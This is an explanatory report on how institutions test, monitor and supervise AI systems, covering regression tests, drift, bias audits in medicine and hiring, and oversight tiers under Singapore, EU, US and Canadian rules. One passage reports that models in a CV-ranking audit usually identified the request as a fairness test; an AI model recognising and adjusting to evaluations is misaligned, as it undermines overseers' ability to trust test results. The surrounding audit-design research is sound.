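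Choosing which risks to test was hard, and TechNode Global reports that the organisers recommend involving subject experts throughout a system's life. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, says people were essential even for interpreting the results. This is a reason to doubt that automated testing will make assurance cheap. Because the companies volunteered, the pilot is better evidence about how to test than about how often systems fail.

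After the pilot, the Infocomm Media Development Authority produced a Starter Kit, which AI Verify Foundation describes as voluntary guidelines for testing the safety of applications built on language models. In July 2025 the pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which still matches deployers with testers, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

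### Testing after release

A system can get worse after release even if the institution hasn't changed it. The institution can detect some of this decline with a regression test, a fixed set of cases that it reruns after every change and on a regular schedule. Because the cases stay the same, a lower score reflects a change in the system, apart from some random variation.

The bank should compare the results letter by letter as well as in total. If the old and new versions both pass 190 of 200 letters, the new one may have corrected eight failures and introduced eight others, two of which might be in letters about bereavements.

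A fixed test set also goes out of date. Suppose the bank starts charging for paper statements, and a fifth of its complaints are soon about a fee that appears in none of the 200 test letters. This change in the inputs is called drift. The regression score stays at 95% while the real summaries get worse. To catch drift, staff have to grade a fresh sample of real letters every week and add the instructive ones to the test set. They can also track figures that need no grading, such as the length, language and topic of letters and how often the assistant declines to answer.

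A mismatch between training data and real-world data does less damage if institutions find it before release. The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank that developed a machine-learning model for its trading business. Tests showed that the training data didn't represent the data the model would process in use, and that the new model didn't consistently outperform the old one. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

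### When the supplier changes the model

Vendors often offer a model under a general name that always points to the latest version. When the vendor replaces that version, the bank's software sends the same requests, but a different model answers them. If nobody announces the change, staff may find out only when the summaries start to look odd.

Version pinning prevents most of this. The bank's software requests one specific version, usually identified by date, and keeps receiving it until the bank decides to switch. The protection is incomplete because vendors eventually retire old versions and may change the safety filters or hardware around a pinned model. The bank should therefore run its regression test daily, even when nothing is supposed to have changed, and record the model version with every output.

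Before a planned upgrade, the bank can run the current and new versions on the regression set, repeat the consistency and robustness tests, and then give the new version a small share of real letters. Rabanser and colleagues recommend similar checks for changes to a system's instructions, because even a small edit can alter an agent's behaviour.

Rollback means returning to the last version that worked. It is quick only if the bank has prepared for it, because an instruction that staff rewrote for the new model may work badly with the old one. The bank has to store the model version, instruction, settings and document index together and restore them as a set. It also has to confirm that the vendor will keep the old version available for long enough. A rollback doesn't correct summaries the faulty version has already written, so staff must find and check them.

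### Deciding when to investigate

The Financial Stability Board advises institutions to set thresholds for acceptable results, for results that need investigation and for serious problems. It can be difficult to tell a real decline from bad luck. Suppose handlers grade 100 summaries a week, and 3% normally contain a serious error. The bank might investigate when seven or more contain one. Chance alone would cause a false alarm in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year, which is tolerable.

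But if the true error rate doubled to 6%, this rule would catch the increase in only about 39% of weeks, and the chance of catching it within four weeks would be about 86%. The bank could lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, or pay handlers to read more letters. Counting errors over several weeks together would also help it detect a slow decline.

Some failures should prompt action after a single case. The bank might investigate every missed death on the day someone finds it, and return to the previous version immediately if the regression test shows that a new version misses deaths the old one caught. For milder results, the Financial Stability Board suggests more testing and closer monitoring, or restricting the system to lower-risk work until the concern is resolved. Someone must have the authority to take these steps without calling a meeting first, particularly when the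 vendor changes the model outside working hours.

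## How is bias detected in generated text?

The bank's complaint assistant may describe customers differently depending on their surname or their English, and the bank could detect this only by comparing many summaries. The bank must first decide what kind of unfairness to look for.

Unequal treatment means a system responds differently to two inputs that are identical except for a personal characteristic, such as gender. Testers look for it by changing that characteristic and comparing the outputs. Unequal error rates mean the system makes more mistakes for one group than another. Testers can measure these rates only if they know the right answers. Unequal outcomes mean one group gets the good result less often, whatever the reason. To measure them, testers need only count the results.

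A system can pass one test for bias and fail another. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply for a job that requires a forklift certificate, which 200 of the men and 100 of the women have. A tool that shortlists exactly the certificate holders treats identical applications alike and makes no errors, yet it shortlists 50% of the men and 25% of the women. Whether this is unfair depends largely on whether the job really needs the certificate, which statistics about the shortlist can't show.

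### Swapping the patient's gender

A paired-prompt test changes one personal characteristic in an input and compares the two outputs. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) applied this test to real notes by social workers about older people in London. Rickman used a language model to write a gender-swapped version of each note, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and the rest stayed the same. He excluded notes that wouldn't make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length, which left 617 pairs. Four models summarised both versions at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries.

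Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any measure, but Google's Gemma showed many. Gemma's summaries used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. Its summaries of one pair of notes described a 78-year-old man with "a complex medical history" and a 78-year-old woman "living alone in a town house". Its summaries of another pair described a man with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, and a woman with "health complications".

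These differences came mainly from what the summaries left out. Rickman checked whether any of 54 medical terms appeared in a summary but not in the original note, and found only 18 cases in about 1.6 million checks. A summary of a woman's note could therefore be accurate and still leave out what a care manager needed to know, like the bank's summary that left out the husband's death.

The average difference was smaller than the examples suggest. Gemma used 15,065 words about physical health for men and 14,391 for women, or about 4.1 and 3.9 per summary. But councils allocate care according to need, so a consistent difference could affect who gets help. Rickman didn't test whether care managers made different decisions after reading the summaries. The two models were also small and dated from 2024, so the results are more useful as evidence that models differ than as a guide to which one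 to buy now.

The choice of measure mattered too. Rickman tried three programs that score how positive a text is, and rejected one because it scored the original notes differently when only the gender changed. The other two scored Gemma's summaries as more positive about women, partly because the summaries left out health problems. A tester who looked only at those scores would not see the omissions and might conclude that Gemma favoured women.

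### Thirty-two versions of each patient

Omar, Soffer and colleagues ran a much larger test, published in Nature Medicine in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* The clinical details stayed the same while race, gender, sexuality, income or housing changed.

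All nine models changed some of their recommendations depending on how the patient was described. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having high incomes, and no further tests more often for those with low incomes. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that LGBTQIA+ subgroups received recommendations for mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as other groups. The original study's abstract instead compares the recommendations with how often an assessment was clinically indicated, and applies the figure only to certain subgroups.

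An unnecessary psychiatric assessment or invasive procedure can harm a patient, so a hospital has to decide whether more or less care would be harmful for each recommendation before it counts the differences. Not every difference is an error, because some patient characteristics are medically relevant. Omar and colleagues compared the models' recommendations with those of physicians for this reason.

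### Bias or noise?

A model's answers vary from run to run, so testers need to know whether the differences favour one group more than chance would explain.

Suppose the bank takes 1,000 letters that mention a death and runs each twice, once with an English surname and once with a Polish one. In 960 pairs, the two summaries either both mention the death or both omit it. In 30 pairs, only the summary with the English surname mentions it, and in 10, only the one with the Polish surname does. McNemar's test ignores the 960 and compares the other two numbers, $b$ and $c$:

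$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-10)^2}{30+10} = 10$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.002, meaning that if the assistant favoured neither surname, a split at least this uneven would occur in about two tests in a thousand. The bank has good evidence of unequal treatment, although the net difference is only 20 letters in 1,000.

If the split had been 300 to 280, the net difference would still be 20 letters, but the statistic would be 0.7 and the p-value about 0.4, because the assistant would be so erratic that a gap of 20 could easily be luck. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Running 50 letters 20 times each produces 1,000 pairs, but these contain much less information than pairs from 1,000 different letters.

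A raw count of changed answers can be a misleading measure of bias. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a description such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to 150 medical exam questions. Across six models and six descriptions, 20.3% of the 5,400 answers differed from the answer to the question with no description. Some of those changes may be bias, but others may come from adding any description at all. The software that added the descriptions used an age of 45 when it found none at the start of the question, even for a case about a newborn. Purkayastha and colleagues therefore call their method a stress test. Comparing the answers for a Black man with those for a White man of the same age would isolate race better.

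Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, measured the share of answers that change when the same prompt runs again, which they call the "noise floor". One model, Ministral 3, gave a different pain rating in 35% of repeats. When Young and Matthews changed the patient's race or sex but kept the same seed, the number that fixes the random choices in sampling, the rating changed only about 5% of the time. Without the noise floor or the fixed seed, a tester could have mistaken random variation for bias.

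### When a test finds nothing

Young and Matthews tested 17 models, in 24 configurations, on 56 cases of patients in pain. They varied the patient's race and sex, which they either stated or implied through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for the number of tests. This correction is essential because about 69 comparisons would otherwise appear significant at the usual 5% threshold by chance.

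A null result is informative only if the test could have found a difference worth worrying about. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a test would have an 80% chance of finding. At the usual 5% threshold, it is roughly

$$\text{minimum detectable difference} \approx 2.8 \times \text{standard error}$$

The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample. For pain ratings, Young and Matthews could rule out differences larger than one point on a ten-point scale, and usually those larger than a quarter of a point. They were much less certain about opioids. In their first study, which had only six cases, they couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended a strong opioid.

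These results seem to conflict with those of Omar and colleagues, probably in part because Omar's team also varied income, housing and sexuality, which Young and Matthews did not. The two studies also tested different models and medical decisions. Young and Matthews cite another study of emergency triage in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race did not. If tests find no bias by race or sex, a hospital shouldn't assume that the model is unbiased in other ways.

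Small design choices can also hide or create a difference. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in the case, and two of the four models copied it every time. Copied ratings could not reveal bias, so they removed the patient's rating from the case. Later, the model Gemma 3 rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher than that of "Greg Baker" but only 0.01 points higher than that of "Todd Walsh", although both names were meant to signal a White man. An audit that used only Greg Baker might have mistaken the effect of one name for a racial difference.

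The choice of model affected the opioid dose far more than the patient's identity did. The same White male patient received the higher dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another, although differences in software and prompt format may explain some of this gap.

### Comparing error rates

To test how well the complaint assistant handles letters from customers writing in their second language, the bank needs real letters from both them and native speakers, with a correct list of the important facts in each. Changing the surname on a letter isn't enough, because the two groups' letters differ in much more than the name. If the assistant misses an important fact in 20 of 400 letters from native speakers (5%) and 36 of 400 from second-language writers (9%), the p-value is about 0.03. But a test with 400 letters per group would detect a true gap of that size only about 60%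 of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the bank would need about 630 letters from each group.

The developers of the consultation tools CAT and Consult made comparisons of this kind using F1 scores. Neither team found evidence of bias.

The Department for Transport used 3,612 answers that 1,204 paid online workers gave to three questions. It estimated how CAT's F1 varied with age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language, holding the others constant. F1 was 0.03 higher for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents than for White respondents. These were the only significant differences among 15 estimates, and they didn't appear consistently when the department analysed the questions separately. The official report says the department tested whether CAT was systematically less accurate for some groups and found no evidence that it was, although Computer Weekly's *Department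 for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* states that it was.

For the 129 people whose main language wasn't English, the F1 was 0.01 lower, with a standard error of about 0.02. The minimum detectable difference was therefore about 0.06, so the test would probably have caught a fall from 0.72 to 0.66 but could have missed a fall to 0.69. For men and women, the minimum detectable difference was about 0.03. The department couldn't analyse the 11 people aged 70 or over or the seven people with no formal qualifications. It also points out that online workers probably have better English and computer skills than the public. The people most likely to write in ways that confuse CAT were therefore largely missing.

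The Incubator for AI had far more data for Consult but examined only one characteristic, whether respondents said they had a disability or health condition. The F1 score was 0.819 for those who did and 0.815 for those who didn't. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the test could have detected a gap of about 0.013, which is small enough for most purposes. But the test wasn't blind. If reviewers accepted a misreading of a disabled person's answer, the misreading counted as a correct label, and a larger sample would not reveal the error.

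A tool can also fail a group by leaving its concerns off the list of themes. The Incubator for AI checked for this by measuring how often reviewers chose "None of the above" for a response. The rate was 4.41% for disabled respondents and 4.39% for others, but it was 5.80% for those who preferred not to answer the disability question. The Department for Transport acknowledges that its own analysis didn't cover this stage.

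### Comparing outcomes

If an employer's tool shortlists 30% of women and 45% of men, the impact ratio is

$$\frac{30\%}{45\%} = 0.67$$

In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, is a sign of possible discrimination. A ratio that low is a reason to investigate but does not prove that the employer broke the law.

The ratio ignores sample size. With 20 women and 20 men, shortlisting rates of 30% and 45% mean six women and nine men, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.3). With 200 of each, the same rates give a p of about 0.002. The ratio also depends on which outcome the employer counts. A tool that passes 98% of men and 80% of women has a ratio of 0.82, above the benchmark, even though it rejects women ten times as often as men.

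New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which is based on these ratios, since July 2023. It covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgment in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must calculate a tool's impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity within the year before an employer uses it. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio or cover age or disability.

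Few employers appear to have published anything. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the others may not have used a covered tool, but outsiders can't tell, because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city agency responsible for enforcing the law had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The law has produced a standard calculation and some public figures, but there is little evidence that it has changed whom employers hire.

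### Testing models that screen CVs

Recent experiments give some reassurance that names don't bias models' judgments. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged job applicants, loan applicants and emergency patients whose cases differed only in the person's name. They rated each case, gave a yes-or-no decision, and ranked cases in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants overall, and the rates for Black and White applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points.

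Vohra and Ravikiran also planted known differences in some rankings to test whether their method would detect them. It measured a large difference of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but couldn't reliably detect one of 0.10. An institution can test its own audit this way before trusting a result that shows no bias. Their null result was strongest for hiring. For lending and triage, their method could have missed a penalty of the size an earlier study had reported.

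Position on the list had at least as much effect as race. The first applicant listed gained 0.11 places on average, so an employer that uses a model to rank people should run the ranking several times, shuffling the order each time. When given the same application under four different names, the models ranked all four equally, and when later asked the purpose of the request, they usually identified it as a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on groups of applications that also differed in quality, which the models rarely identified as a test without prompting.

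The format of a test question can create what looks like illegal discrimination. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, asked nine open-weight models to choose between pairs of CVs. When the models had to pick a winner, the apparent impact ratio was 0.39 against an Anglo-Australian comparator. When they could declare a tie, most models did so at least 94% of the time and the disparity disappeared. The models forced to choose had mostly picked whichever CV came first. An employer whose system never allows ties should still take the forced-choice result seriously, because its applicants would face the same arbitrary choices.

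### Political slant

A government department may also want to know whether a model favours one side in politics. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents saw most of the models as leaning left, and Republicans and Democrats broadly agreed on this. An accurate answer can still seem slanted, since it may suit one party better than the other.

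Paired prompts can also test whether a model treats opposing political views equally. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing viewpoints, such as one for an essay defending a policy and one for an essay attacking it. A judge model then checked whether the tested model responded to both requests equally thoroughly and willingly. Scores ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Anthropic's own models at 94% and 95%. Those models are now old, and Claude was the main judge, but a department could reuse the method with its own topics and graders. The method works best for questions of value, because equally strong arguments for both sides of a factual question may mean that one of the answers is wrong.

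US federal agencies must now address bias in their contracts for large language models. On 11 December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, which implements a July 2025 executive order on "woke AI". Agencies must require the models they buy to follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" covers factual accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means not favouring a partisan or ideological view unless the user asks for one. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement procedures.

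The memorandum relies mainly on vendors' documentation and a way for users to report problems. It sets no numerical test, so two agencies could reach different conclusions about the same model. The executive order also calls diversity, equity and inclusion an example of ideological dogma, which is a contested political judgment. An agency would do better to publish its test questions and grading rules than to declare a model neutral.

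### Removing names

Many employers remove names from applications so that reviewers can't infer gender or ethnicity. This works poorly with language models, because they can infer both from other details. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that the languages listed on an anonymised CV were enough to identify ethnicity almost perfectly, and that leisure and extracurricular activities revealed gender.

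Chen and Xiao found that deleting the list of languages as well wouldn't be enough to hide an applicant's background. They wrote 620 CVs that all listed only English, varying a short section on community work and interests. The models identified the intended background 76% of the time overall. They were right every time when the clues were obvious, and between 9% and 69% of the time, depending on the model, when the clues were faint. Removing the whole section would hide these clues but also discard relevant experience.

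Applicants increasingly use models to write their CVs, which may introduce further clues to their gender and ethnicity. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger and Veit, 2026) tests whether gender and ethnicity can still be recovered after anonymisation. Models wrote German CVs from anonymous job profiles, with only the applicant's name changed.

A model that can infer a candidate's background doesn't necessarily discriminate. When Chen and Xiao's models scored CVs for real job descriptions, any common difference in scores between minority and Anglo-Australian candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100. Removing names is an easy precaution, but it can't guarantee equal treatment. It also makes bias harder to measure, unless the employer keeps the demographic data separately for audits.

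### Telling the model to be fair

Instructing a model to ignore race and gender takes almost no effort and is useful, but it doesn't always reduce bias. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that in the study by Omar and colleagues, prompting of this kind reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o.

Anti-bias instructions may also stop working in real use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that such instructions worked in simple hiring tests. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top candidates, gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared. The models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, so an audit that looked only for bias against Black candidates and women would have missed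 the problem. An employer should therefore test the full prompt it uses, and retest it whenever the job description or the instructions change.

### Changing the model's internals

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model's internal activity. They compared this activity on inputs associated with different races and genders, found the patterns that distinguished the groups, and set those patterns to a neutral value while the model ran. This kept the gaps below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1, with little loss of general ability.

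Like other methods that work inside the model, this one is unavailable to an employer that uses a vendor's closed model. It also works only on characteristics that engineers choose to look for. Neutralising race and gender might not remove a bias against older applicants or people with career gaps. The method could do harm in medicine, where a patient's sex can be essential to a diagnosis.

Human review isn't a dependable remedy either, since recruiters can follow biased advice. The contrast between Llama 3 and Gemma suggests that choosing a different model may help more, provided the institution tests the models on its own documents. The institution can also give the model less discretion over what to include. For example, a council could require every care summary to list the person's diagnoses, recent falls and the tasks they can't do alone, then count the omissions separately for men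 and women.

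## How do institutions decide how much supervision a use needs?

Checking AI output takes people's time, so an institution has to choose where to spend it. Suppose the bank has a second assistant that sends 10,000 replies a day to customers' questions. If a careful check takes two minutes, the bank would need about 48 people working full-time to check every reply. A two-minute check on a £400,000 payment, however, would clearly be worthwhile. Institutions and regulators therefore sort AI uses into tiers and require more supervision for the higher ones.

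### What raises the need for supervision

The first consideration is how badly an error could hurt someone. An employee who gets the wrong expenses limit from a search tool loses a little time. A customer whose mortgage application fails because of an invented debt may lose the house they wanted to buy. Whether the bank can undo the damage matters almost as much. It can refund a wrong fee in full. It can unfreeze an account in minutes, but the customer's rent payment may already have bounced. If it sends an instant payment to the wrong account, it may never get the money back.

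The less likely people are to notice an error afterwards, the more it is worth checking for it beforehand. A customer who is charged twice will phone, but one who is wrongly told that she has no right to a refund will probably believe it, and nobody will phone to report that a summary left out a death.

Volume multiplies the harm. A rough estimate for any use is

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times e \times (1-d) \times h$$

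where $N$ is the number of outputs, $e$ is the share with a serious error, $d$ is the share of those errors that someone catches in time, and $h$ is the average cost of an error that nobody catches.

Suppose the customer assistant sends 200,000 replies a month and 1% contain a serious error. Someone catches half of these, and each of the others costs £20. The expected harm is £20,000 a month. An agent that makes 2,000 payments a month might get only 0.1% wrong, with someone again catching half, but lose £20,000 on each of the others. Its expected harm is also £20,000. (All these figures are invented.)

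The two uses still need different supervision. Spending two minutes checking each payment would take about 67 hours a month, which is manageable for the bank. Checking every reply would take about 6,700 hours, so the bank would do better to reduce the errors at their source and read a sample of replies. The estimate is also a poor guide to rare disasters, because a thousand small losses and a slight chance of one enormous payment can have the same average.

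Autonomy is how much a system does before a person checks its work. An assistant that drafts a letter waits for someone to review it, but an agent may change the address on an account and send a payment there before anyone checks. The supervision a use needs also depends on what the system can access. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) gives the example of an agent that has an unimportant task but can access sensitive data or computer systems, and so could do serious harm if it acted outside its limits.

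For this reason the FSB assesses materiality and risk separately. It applies the term "materiality" rather narrowly, to a use's importance to the institution's viability, critical operations and legal duties, including those to customers. "Risk" covers the features of the use that could cause harm. The agent in the example has low materiality and high risk, so a bank that rated only materiality would supervise it too lightly.

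Explainability matters most when a reviewer has nothing to check the output against. A complaint handler can check a summary against the original letter without knowing how the model works. If a system returns only "fraud risk: high", the handler has to trust it or redo the investigation.

An institution that scores these factors shouldn't simply average them. On a scale from 1 to 5, a payment agent might score 5 for severity and 5 for irreversibility, but 3 for autonomy, 2 for volume, 2 for the chance that an error goes unnoticed and 1 for difficulty of explanation. The average is 3, the middle of the scale. To avoid underrating such a use, the institution could put any use whose errors would be severe and irreversible in the top tier.

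The FSB advises institutions to assess both inherent risk, the risk before any controls, and residual risk, the risk that remains after them. Inherent risk should determine how much supervision a use gets. Residual risk already reflects the effect of human review, so a bank that relied on it could conclude that it needs fewer reviewers.

### Six forms of oversight

The FSB describes six common forms of human oversight. Most of the examples here are its own.

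| Form | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve each decision before it takes effect | Approving a health insurance claim |
| Human-on-the-loop | Monitor a system that proceeds by itself, and step in when necessary | Taking over from a chatbot when a customer becomes frustrated |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from software that watches the system | Investigating a sudden fall in accuracy |
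| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the system has and set its limits | Choosing which tools an agent may use |
| Kill switch | Stop the system or reduce its powers | Shutting down a trading algorithm |
| Contestability | Hear appeals and correct outcomes | Reconsidering a refused loan |

An institution can combine these, because they work at different times. The bank's managers might decide that the customer assistant can't discuss bereavements (human-in-command), staff might take over difficult conversations (human-on-the-loop), and a complaints team might hear from customers who got bad answers (contestability).

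Having a person approve every decision is the strictest form of supervision, and the FSB suggests it where accuracy matters more than speed. This is impractical for a trading algorithm that acts in thousandths of a second, so a trading firm relies on preset limits and a kill switch.

Human-on-the-loop supervision depends on whatever prompts the person to step in. The FSB mentions low confidence scores and software that detects frustration. Neither is dependable, because the Department for Transport's consultation tool gave very high probabilities even to answers that reviewers thought wrong, and a customer who calmly accepts a wrong answer shows no frustration.

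AI-in-the-loop oversight can cover far more outputs than people can read, so the FSB expects institutions to need it as their AI uses multiply. But the monitoring software, like an LLM judge, may share the errors of the system it checks.

A kill switch is useful only if the bank can manage without the system. The FSB's version therefore includes returning the system's work to people in stages. Contestability is limited because people can't appeal against a decision they don't know about. The widow could object only after learning that a summary had omitted her husband's death.

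### How four sets of rules sort uses

Singapore lets each financial institution decide how much supervision its uses of AI need. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and each institution should decide how best to meet them given the nature and scale of its AI use (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). Institutions also remain accountable for AI that outside companies build or run for them (CNA, 2026, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*).

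Under MAS's November 2025 draft, an institution would rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it, then match the controls to the rating, according to Fintech News Singapore. Every institution would need basic policies, and those that had built AI into their business processes would have more extensive duties, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* explains.

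According to Digital Policy Alert, the duties on senior oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and staff capability apply from 7 October 2028. The draft had proposed a single 12-month transition (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). Many law firms' summaries describe that draft, so a bank should plan from the October 2026 text. MAS checks compliance through its ordinary supervision. Its guidelines aren't binding law, but a bank that departs from them may get a worse risk assessment.

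US federal agencies have a single higher tier for AI uses, called "high-impact". The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) created it in memorandum M-25-21, issued on 3 April 2025. A use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. This includes effects on access to credit, housing, jobs and government services. Each agency classifies its own uses, although OMB lists some that it presumes to be high-impact. A use can be high-impact even if a person approves every decision.

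Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum practices to their high-impact uses. They must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. An agency that can't do this must stop using the system, unless its own chief AI officer, who does most of the checking, waives a requirement in writing. The officer reports waivers to OMB, and the agency publishes a summary of them.

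The European Union's AI Act identifies high-risk uses mainly by listing them. The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, screening job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. The provider makes the first classification when it states what the system is for. A bank that adapts a general-purpose assistant to assess borrowers becomes a provider, with a provider's duties. A listed use can be excluded from the high-risk category if the system only performs a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles individuals.

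Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

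These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers of most listed systems check their own compliance before sale. National authorities can investigate afterwards and impose fines. For banks, the authority is normally the financial supervisor.

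Canada uses a questionnaire. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make administrative decisions for federal departments or help officials to make them. The department answers questions about the system and its effects, and its score places the system in one of four levels:

| Level | Likely effects of decisions | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system may decide alone |
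| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system may decide alone |
| III | High, continuing and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person makes the final decision |

From level II up, the department must also have an expert review the system. It publishes its answers to the questionnaire and at least a summary of the review, so outsiders can see how it reached its score. None of the other three sets of rules requires as much disclosure about each classification.

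Under Canada's scoring, a department with good enough safeguards can deduct 15% from its score. Level III starts just above 50% of the maximum score, so the deduction would move a system at 55% down to level II, where no person has to make the final decision. The department might have earned the deduction with good data security and public consultation, neither of which replaces a person's judgment of an individual case.

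### Four uses in one bank

Suppose the bank uses generative AI to search its internal policies, answer customers, draft credit memos and make payments. A credit memo sets out a borrower's finances and recommends whether to lend. No bank is subject to all four sets of rules, because the American and Canadian ones bind government bodies. Those two columns of the table therefore show how the rules would apply to a government lender using the same systems. The ratings for Singapore are guesses, since each institution sets its own.

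| Use | Singapore | EU | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching policies | Probably low | Not high-risk | Not high-impact | Not covered |
| Answering customers | Probably medium | Not high-risk, but customers must know it is AI | Not high-impact if it only gives information | Not covered if it only gives information |
| Drafting credit memos | Probably high | High-risk for individuals, not for companies | High-impact if the memo is a principal basis for the decision | Covered, at a level that depends on the score |
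| Making payments | Probably high | Not high-risk | Depends on what the payment is for | Covered only if the payment involves a decision about a client |

Policy search needs the least supervision because employees can check answers against the policy, and most mistakes are easy to correct. The bank could review a small sample of answers each month and give staff a button for reporting bad ones. The main danger is that the tool's role grows without anyone noticing. If branch staff start pasting its answers into emails to customers, the tool is being used for customer service with controls meant only for policy search.

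The customer assistant's errors are small, but there are many and customers often can't recognise them. Human approval is too slow and expensive, so the bank would rely on human-on-the-loop supervision and a weekly sample. It should also send subjects such as fraud, debt and bereavement straight to staff, without waiting for a customer to sound upset.

Credit memos are fewer and matter more. Applicants may never see the memo, so the bank can't count on them to correct it. A loan officer should compare each memo's main figures with the applicant's documents and approve the memo before anyone acts on it. Explainability matters most for this use, because the officer can verify an income but can't easily verify a judgment that the borrower is "overstretched".

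For payments, the FSB suggests that institutions require human approval for transactions above a certain value, prevent agents from using payment systems directly, and record every transaction. A value limit isn't enough by itself. With a limit of £1,000 per transaction and no daily cap, an agent stuck in a loop could make 500 payments of £990 and lose £495,000.

The rules differ most on payments. The EU's high-risk list includes a tool that assesses someone for a £2,000 personal loan but doesn't include payments, so an agent that can empty a company's account isn't classed as high-risk. Other EU laws on payments and operational resilience still apply. The list makes sense as protection for people's fundamental rights, but it is a poor guide to how much supervision a bank needs for its own safety.

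Similarly, a credit memo supporting a £20 million loan to a company isn't high-risk under the EU list, even if a mistake in it could cost the bank far more than any consumer loan. The same memo would probably get a high rating under the Singapore draft's three measures because of its possible impact on the bank.

The rules also differ on whether a system can avoid the strictest category because a person makes the final decision. For an American agency, it depends on whether the memo is a principal basis for the decision, regardless of who signs it. Canada's directive also covers systems that only assist an official. Under the EU Act, a provider's argument that drafting a memo is merely preparatory would probably fail if the borrower is an individual, because evaluating a person's finances from personal data is a form of profiling.

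An international bank would be wise to rate every use on the factors first, then treat each country's list as a minimum. If it started with the EU list, it might put most of its effort into small consumer loans and supervise its payment agent too little. If it used only its own ratings, it could miss a legal duty.

### Are detailed requirements worth the trouble?

Financial firms generally support flexible rules. According to Tan, MAS reported "strong support" in its consultation for a principles-based approach proportionate to risk. ASIFMA (2026), which represents securities and capital markets firms in Asia, told MAS in January that it strongly supported the aim of responsible adoption, though this doesn't necessarily mean it supports every control. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* describes the draft as generally less prescriptive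 than the EU Act but detailed enough to require major compliance work.

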